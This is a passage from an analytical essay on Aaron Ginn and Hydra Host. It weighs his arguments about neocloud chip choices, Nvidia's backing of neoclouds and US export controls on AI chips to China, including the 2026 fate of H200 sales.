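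Robbins argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, CoreWeave would still want to serve the 90%. But this argument ignores the supply of each chip. If 10% of renters wanted TPUs and TPUs made up only 5% of the capacity for rent, they could earn more than GPUs. TPUs would still be riskier for a small data center, because it would have fewer potential customers to replace one that left.

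Google can take over that risk. After its talks with the larger neoclouds failed, it made a deal with Fluidstack, a newer company, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic. It also guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for the project. Ginn's argument is weakest for projects like this one, because Fluidstack has a customer and Google's guarantee and so does not need a broad market for TPUs.

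However, a site with 60 servers, typical of Hydra Host's partners, is too small to interest Anthropic on its own, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the company will deliver TPUs to a "select group of customers". A partner of this size will mostly rent to companies that already use Nvidia's chips, so Ginn's advice makes sense for it.

The advice also depends on what the GPUs cost. In August 2026, Nvidia's chip prices were rising by about 17%, according to a report cited by The Next Web. A data center can charge customers more for a popular chip and still earn less from it if it also has to pay Nvidia more for the chip. If profit margins are as thin as McKinsey estimated, an increase that large could matter more than an occasional idle week.

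AMD offers small operators another option because it sells to anyone. TensorWave, a neocloud built around AMD's GPUs, raised $350 million from investors led by AMD and Magnetar, which has also invested in Hydra Host. According to theCUBE, TensorWave planned to double its capacity in 2026 and is developing ScalarLM, open software that makes it easier to move work between Nvidia and AMD. The funding shows that a neocloud can raise money without Nvidia, but it isn't a neutral test of demand because some of the money came from AMD.

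Software like ScalarLM could weaken the case for Nvidia over the life of a server bought today. Boroditsky knows of several companies working on ways to run the same programs on different chips. He expects that no single brand will dominate the market, as he said had happened with ordinary processors.

### Why Nvidia supports neoclouds

Nvidia invests in neoclouds, which then buy its GPUs, and it rents some of those GPUs back. The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay Lambda $1.5 billion over time in two such rental deals, after a similar arrangement with CoreWeave. The rent adds to a neocloud's reported revenue, which makes it easier for the company to sell shares to the public.

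Nvidia has also moved into property and power. In August 2026, it bought a stake in Cloverleaf, its third investment in a land and power company that month. In July, The Next Web cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia was the unnamed tenant of Hut 8's $50 billion data center in Texas.

Ginn thinks Nvidia and the large cloud companies are distancing themselves from each other. In December 2025, he said the cloud companies were building their own chips because they were "trying to delever from NVIDIA", or depend on it less. In June 2026, he said that "public cloud is dead" and that Nvidia was putting "a ton of free cash flow" behind the same idea. His reasons then were mostly political, as he expects governments to want AI for health care, education and defense to run inside their own countries, on servers rented from local companies.

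The harshest version of the theory comes from the description of Ginn's August 2025 episode of Pitch The PM, not from Ginn's own words. According to the description, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was building an ecosystem "designed to sideline the hyperscalers, financing their destruction". Patel argues more mildly, in his interview with Sequoia Capital, that Huang is funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world".

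Patel's version makes commercial sense. A neocloud has no chip of its own to promote, so it will probably use its power to run Nvidia's GPUs, while Google or Amazon might use the same power for TPUs or Trainium. When power is scarce, Nvidia gains by helping neoclouds secure it. But the investments would also make sense if Nvidia only wanted to sell more chips, so they do not prove that it is trying to weaken the hyperscalers.

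If Nvidia did want to destroy the hyperscalers, it has made little progress. Google and Amazon have both won enormous commitments from Anthropic, partly because of the chips they designed. Hyperscalers are also often the neoclouds' largest customers, so some of Nvidia's support for neoclouds adds to the capacity that hyperscalers can rent. If the hyperscalers later move that work to their own chips, the neoclouds will lose the income and Nvidia may lose orders.

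### Hydra Host's ties to Nvidia

Hydra Host is one of the companies that Nvidia supports. In June 2025, it joined Nvidia's marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton (Hydra Host, 2025), which gave it another place to sell capacity from its partners, who had bought Nvidia chips. Hydra Host also earns money by helping data centers order Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia invested in its 2026 funding round.

Ginn therefore has good reason to praise Nvidia and play down its rivals, so his word alone is not enough to establish how many customers want TPUs. The agreement of neocloud executives only partly supports his claim, because Nvidia is the main supplier to Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave and a key investor in them. Nvidia's growing share of inference is better evidence for his argument, as is Google's decision to guarantee billions of dollars of debt to get TPUs into someone else's data center.

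Hydra Host has less to lose than those companies if customers turn to other chips. "We do not own a single GPU," it wrote when it announced the round, so a fall in the value of GPUs would hurt its partners first. Ginn says Hydra Host's software works with servers from any manufacturer and that its partners' data centers are full of Nvidia GPUs because customers want them. If demand changed, Hydra Host could in principle switch to other chips, though it would then be competing with one of its own investors.

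Nvidia's and Hydra Host's interests fit together quite well in practice, although The Next Web's headline, *Nvidia is backing a startup that turns its own GPUs into a commodity*, suggests a conflict. Hydra Host wants customers to care less about whose servers they rent, which need not make them more willing to give up Nvidia's chips. Ginn's business works best if customers can easily switch clouds but still find it hard to switch chips.

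## Who should get access to AI compute

Ginn wants American companies to sell AI hardware almost everywhere. The first principle in his Fox News article *US needs a new Monroe Doctrine* (2025) is "Flood the world with American AI Hardware". He hopes other countries will depend on American chips and software as much as they do on the dollar. More hardware sales would also mean more business for Hydra Host.

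Ginn mainly criticizes US export controls, which require a license to sell certain chips or chipmaking tools abroad. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended limits to many friendly countries. Ginn complained that it treated Portugal and Switzerland like Yemen and Ukraine. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

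### Exporting AI the way Boeing exports aircraft

Two weeks later, in the Wall Street Journal article *The Case for Exporting American AI* (2025), Ginn defended President Trump's deals to send AI chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Critics said the deals could give China a back door to American GPUs, and Representative Ro Khanna said they would export American jobs. Ginn replied that Washington can no longer control who builds AI data centers, only whose equipment goes into them. He feared that the equipment would otherwise come from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. He expected Huawei to sell "good enough" GPUs below cost, which would expose allied data centers to surveillance and sabotage.

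Ginn later compared Nvidia to Boeing, asking the hosts of TBPN in December 2025, "Do you want Boeing in China?" According to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn on why America must become an AI exporter like Boeing* (2025), which covers an earlier interview, he thought the United States should let other countries fly but make sure they fly American planes, so that Washington could use their dependence as leverage in disputes over trade or Taiwan.

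Ginn wants governments to steer buyers away from Chinese AI hardware. In his May article, he proposed tariffs on Chinese GPUs, a global registry of firms that use Huawei's AI equipment, and a rule that American data must run on American chips. Companies that chose Huawei over Nvidia could be blacklisted.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an AI company can use Nvidia's GPUs to build a rival to American AI models, whereas an airline can't use a Boeing to build a rival to Boeing. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) makes this objection to the White House's export strategy, which closely resembles Ginn's. Buyers of American chips can run any model they like. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open-source models, and many of Qwen's users were Western companies with American chips.

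Ginn also drew a lesson from telecoms, where he said the United States told other countries not to buy network equipment from Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE but had nothing to offer them instead. White House officials have made the same comparison. AI Frontiers answers that a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software with it, while a GPU doesn't tie its owner to any particular AI model. Ginn's claim is stronger when he limits it to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since GPU owners do mostly rely on that. But in his May article he also promised that allies would build AI on American "values and standards", which chip sales alone can't secure.

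The threat from Huawei was also less immediate than Ginn suggested. In July 2025 he wrote that Huawei was expected to ship millions of GPUs within a year. AI Frontiers cited an estimate of 805,000 for 2025, too few to meet even China's demand, and said that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips. A country that couldn't buy from Nvidia that year would have struggled to buy large numbers of chips from Huawei instead.

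AI Frontiers favors renting foreign customers access to chips in data centers in the United States or closely allied countries, where American cloud companies could check who the customers were and what they were doing. That would suit a country that only wants computing capacity, but not one that wants to own and control the machines.

### The El Salvador project

Hydra Host arranged El Salvador's purchase of Nvidia B300 chips for the country's National Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. On June 26, 2025, after Ginn met with President Nayib Bukele, Hydra Host (2025) announced the project as the "world's first sovereign deployment" of the chips. "Sovereign" here means that the government would control the system itself.

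At that stage, El Salvador had secured a "sovereign quote" that promised early access to chips not yet on general sale, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Secures First Sovereign Quote for Nvidia Blackwell B300 AI Chips* (2025). The chips had arrived by mid-November. Ginn said El Salvador was the first country in Latin America to receive them, according to the same outlet's *First in Latin America* (2025), which also reported that engineers still had to install them at a geothermal power plant. On November 19, Hydra Host (2025) announced that it had delivered the systems and provided engineering support.

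El Salvador's government planned to use AI in health, education, agriculture and environmental management, according to El Salvador in English's *Bukele Positions El Salvador as an AI Leader with NVIDIA B300 Acquisition* (2025). Hydra Host said it would open offices in the country. Ginn had said El Salvador would probably be the "51st or 52nd country" in the company's network. He may have meant data centers rather than countries, since the blogger tucoschild, in *Volcano Powered Data Centers*, described the company as managing GPUs in more than 50 data centers.

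The project seems to be small. The same blogger, tucoschild, gives a figure of 16 GPUs but doesn't make clear whether that is the whole order or one system. If it is the whole order, it would fill two standard servers, which is enough to run AI models for some public services but would give Washington very little leverage. The project shows that Hydra Host can get new Nvidia chips to a small government within five months. It is weak evidence about the contest with Huawei, because nothing suggests that El Salvador would otherwise have bought Chinese chips.

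### The case for selling to China

Ginn calls himself a China hawk, but he wants Nvidia to sell to China. In July 2025 the dispute was over the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls. The Trump administration had stopped its sale to China in April and was now reversing that decision. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had criticized Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, over his dealings with China. Ginn defended Huang in the Journal with *Don't Surrender China's AI Market* (2025).

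He explained his reasoning most fully on TBPN that December. Beijing will pay for domestic chips whatever Washington does, which he called the "supply" side of the problem. China's large technology companies would still rather buy from Nvidia. If the United States stops them, it also creates "demand" for Chinese chips, and Huawei gains customers it could not have won by itself. If Nvidia can sell to them, those companies keep writing software for CUDA, and some of their money goes to the United States instead of Huawei.

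One of the hosts did not believe that China would stop investing in its own chips just because it could buy Nvidia's. Ginn was content for the subsidies to continue, and his argument doesn't depend on China ending them. He assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy what they want, and that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers more than it hurts Chinese AI companies.

*Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports part of this. It says the controls led China to speed up its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. But that alone doesn't make the controls a mistake, because they may have slowed China's AI companies in the meantime.

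### Whether controls slow China down

Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin made that case in an August 2025 letter in The Wall Street Journal, *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) republished. They were answering a third Journal article by Ginn, published on August 6, about the Chinese AI company Z.ai. They called the controls a "speed bump" rather than a wall, and noted that DeepSeek's founder had named chip controls as his company's biggest constraint.

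Ginn replied with his own letter, which a reader copied into the comments under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025). He pointed out that DeepSeek had released new models despite the controls and that Z.ai's best work relied on chips more advanced than the H20. Nvidia shared the letter on X on August 15 and said that the H20 controls "didn't slow China".

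Neither example proves that. A company can release new models and still be slower than it would have been with more chips. The H20 ban had also lasted only about three months, so companies may have trained those models on chips they already had. Z.ai's use of better chips suggests that some got past the controls, but also that access to better chips helps. Ginn himself wrote in May that China had used loopholes to get billions of dollars' worth of American GPUs, "thereby turbocharging its AI initiatives". If he was right, a ban that kept those chips out would have slowed China's AI development.

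By December he had softened a little. He told TBPN that slowing China's progress on AI models was a reasonable argument for controls, though he still disagreed with it. He was harsher on people who treat chips as weapons. The debate is confused, he said, because "you think an h 200 is an f 35", and he saw no way to have a rational conversation with someone who thinks of the chip as a missile. (The H200 is a much more powerful GPU than the H20.)

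But people can support controls without believing that a GPU is a weapon. AI Frontiers raises concerns about models that help with command and control, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* adds military modeling and intelligence analysis. Ginn himself warned in his Fox News article that the United States could lose "the framework that made us a superpower" if China built artificial general intelligence independently and exported its standards to America's allies. Someone who takes that warning seriously has a good reason to want China to have fewer chips.

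### Whether sales keep China dependent

In his July article, Ginn compared China buying Nvidia's hardware to a person owning a PlayStation, which doesn't make that person Sony. He argued that Nvidia keeps the software, tools and developer community that make the hardware valuable.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied in *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling* (The Wall Street Journal) that similar hopes had failed before. American companies in telecoms, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors have accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology. He wrote that those firms then sold the technology abroad at below-market prices, and that the United States became dependent on China instead.

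Pottinger and Tobin added that a customer may stay loyal to a supplier in a free market, but that Beijing has spent decades replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones. They expected it to press Nvidia for its chip designs and then drop the company. Ginn answered that they had confused buying a semiconductor with making one, and that Nvidia's hardware is useless without its CUDA software.

This is a good answer to the fear that China will copy a chip it has bought, but a weaker one to the fear that China will replace Nvidia, because Beijing can tell companies to use a worse chip. The TBPN hosts raised a related problem by asking whether Tesla's sales in China had helped Chinese carmakers catch up. Ginn accepted that China would copy whatever it could. He compared Nvidia to McDonald's and Starbucks, which do well in China despite local competition, but neither faces a government campaign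 to replace it.

Chinese companies depended on American chips at the time. According to AI Frontiers, developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 on American hardware. Ginn can cite this as proof of Nvidia's hold on Chinese companies, but it also shows how much the chips had helped China build models that compete with American ones.

### Why Ginn would restrict tools but not chips

Ginn would rather stop China from making advanced chips than from buying them. A GPU can be used for some years, but a company that buys chipmaking machines can keep producing GPUs for as long as the machines last. "I wanna mitigate their ability to make chips," he told TBPN. He thought China still lacked the skill to manufacture at scale. According to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025), he had made the same distinction in August, when he worried about lithography machines and chip-design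 software rather than Nvidia's products.

He told TBPN in December that this had generally been his position, but in his Journal article in May he had argued the opposite. He wrote that regulating access to "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" would not work because Huawei would soon be self-sufficient. He has not explained the change.

The later position fits the evidence better. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts. AI Frontiers cited analysts who expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more of this memory. Memory is a component rather than a tool, but the controls on it work the way Ginn recommends.

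His two policies conflict, however. If restrictions on tools and memory keep Huawei from making enough chips, Chinese companies will be short of compute for at least a few years unless Nvidia can sell them GPUs. Ginn could answer that a ban on those sales would still bring Huawei more customers, giving it money and experience that would help it in the long run. The choice depends on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the strength of China's chip industry in the 2030s.

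### What happened to the H200

Trump put part of Ginn's policy into practice in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The administration justified this as "strategic obsolescence", since the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Ginn welcomed the decision but had no strong view on which model Nvidia should sell.

The Commerce Department published the new rule on January 15, 2026. Officials would now judge each application individually instead of refusing it by default, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The rule also limited the volume of sales and required outside testing and strict checks on customers. Because a Taiwanese company makes the chips, Nvidia had to bring them into the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them to China.

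At first, almost no H200s reached China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold none there. CSIS blamed restrictions by the US and Chinese governments. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* reported that Huang put Nvidia's share of China's AI market at practically zero, down from about 70% at its height.

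This supports Ginn's premise that Beijing will promote Chinese chips whatever Washington does. But it counts against his claim on TBPN, the day after the approval, that the hosts were overestimating the Chinese government's control over companies. The companies wanted the chips and had American permission to buy them, but Beijing still kept most of the chips out.

In July, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference. This is close to what Pottinger and Tobin had predicted. Beijing was letting companies use Nvidia chips where Chinese chips were weakest and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

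The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

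Demand was still strong. In the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Ginn was right that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. The prices also suggest that supply restrictions were making compute scarce and expensive in China, as supporters of controls intend, although by then Beijing was responsible for much of the restriction.

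On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation there in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) noted.

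The H200 was an imperfect test of Ginn's policy because the approval came after three years of controls, which may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. Ginn could argue that earlier sales would have kept Chinese companies buying from Nvidia. But in December 2025 he advised the United States to start selling then, when Beijing was no longer willing to let its companies buy freely.

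Washington was also moving to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and others have been using large numbers of these chips in data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In January, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing interest in Congress in limiting such remote access. The Commerce Department issued a rule on it on November 16, the day before Nvidia announced its halt, according to CNAS. Hydra Host has an interest in the outcome because its partners rent out GPUs in several Asian countries.

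Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, may be a better test of Ginn's argument. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards. At list price, the order is worth more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's H200-generation sales in its last quarter of shipments. If Beijing lets the cards in, three of China's largest technology companies will have a strong reason to keep using CUDA.
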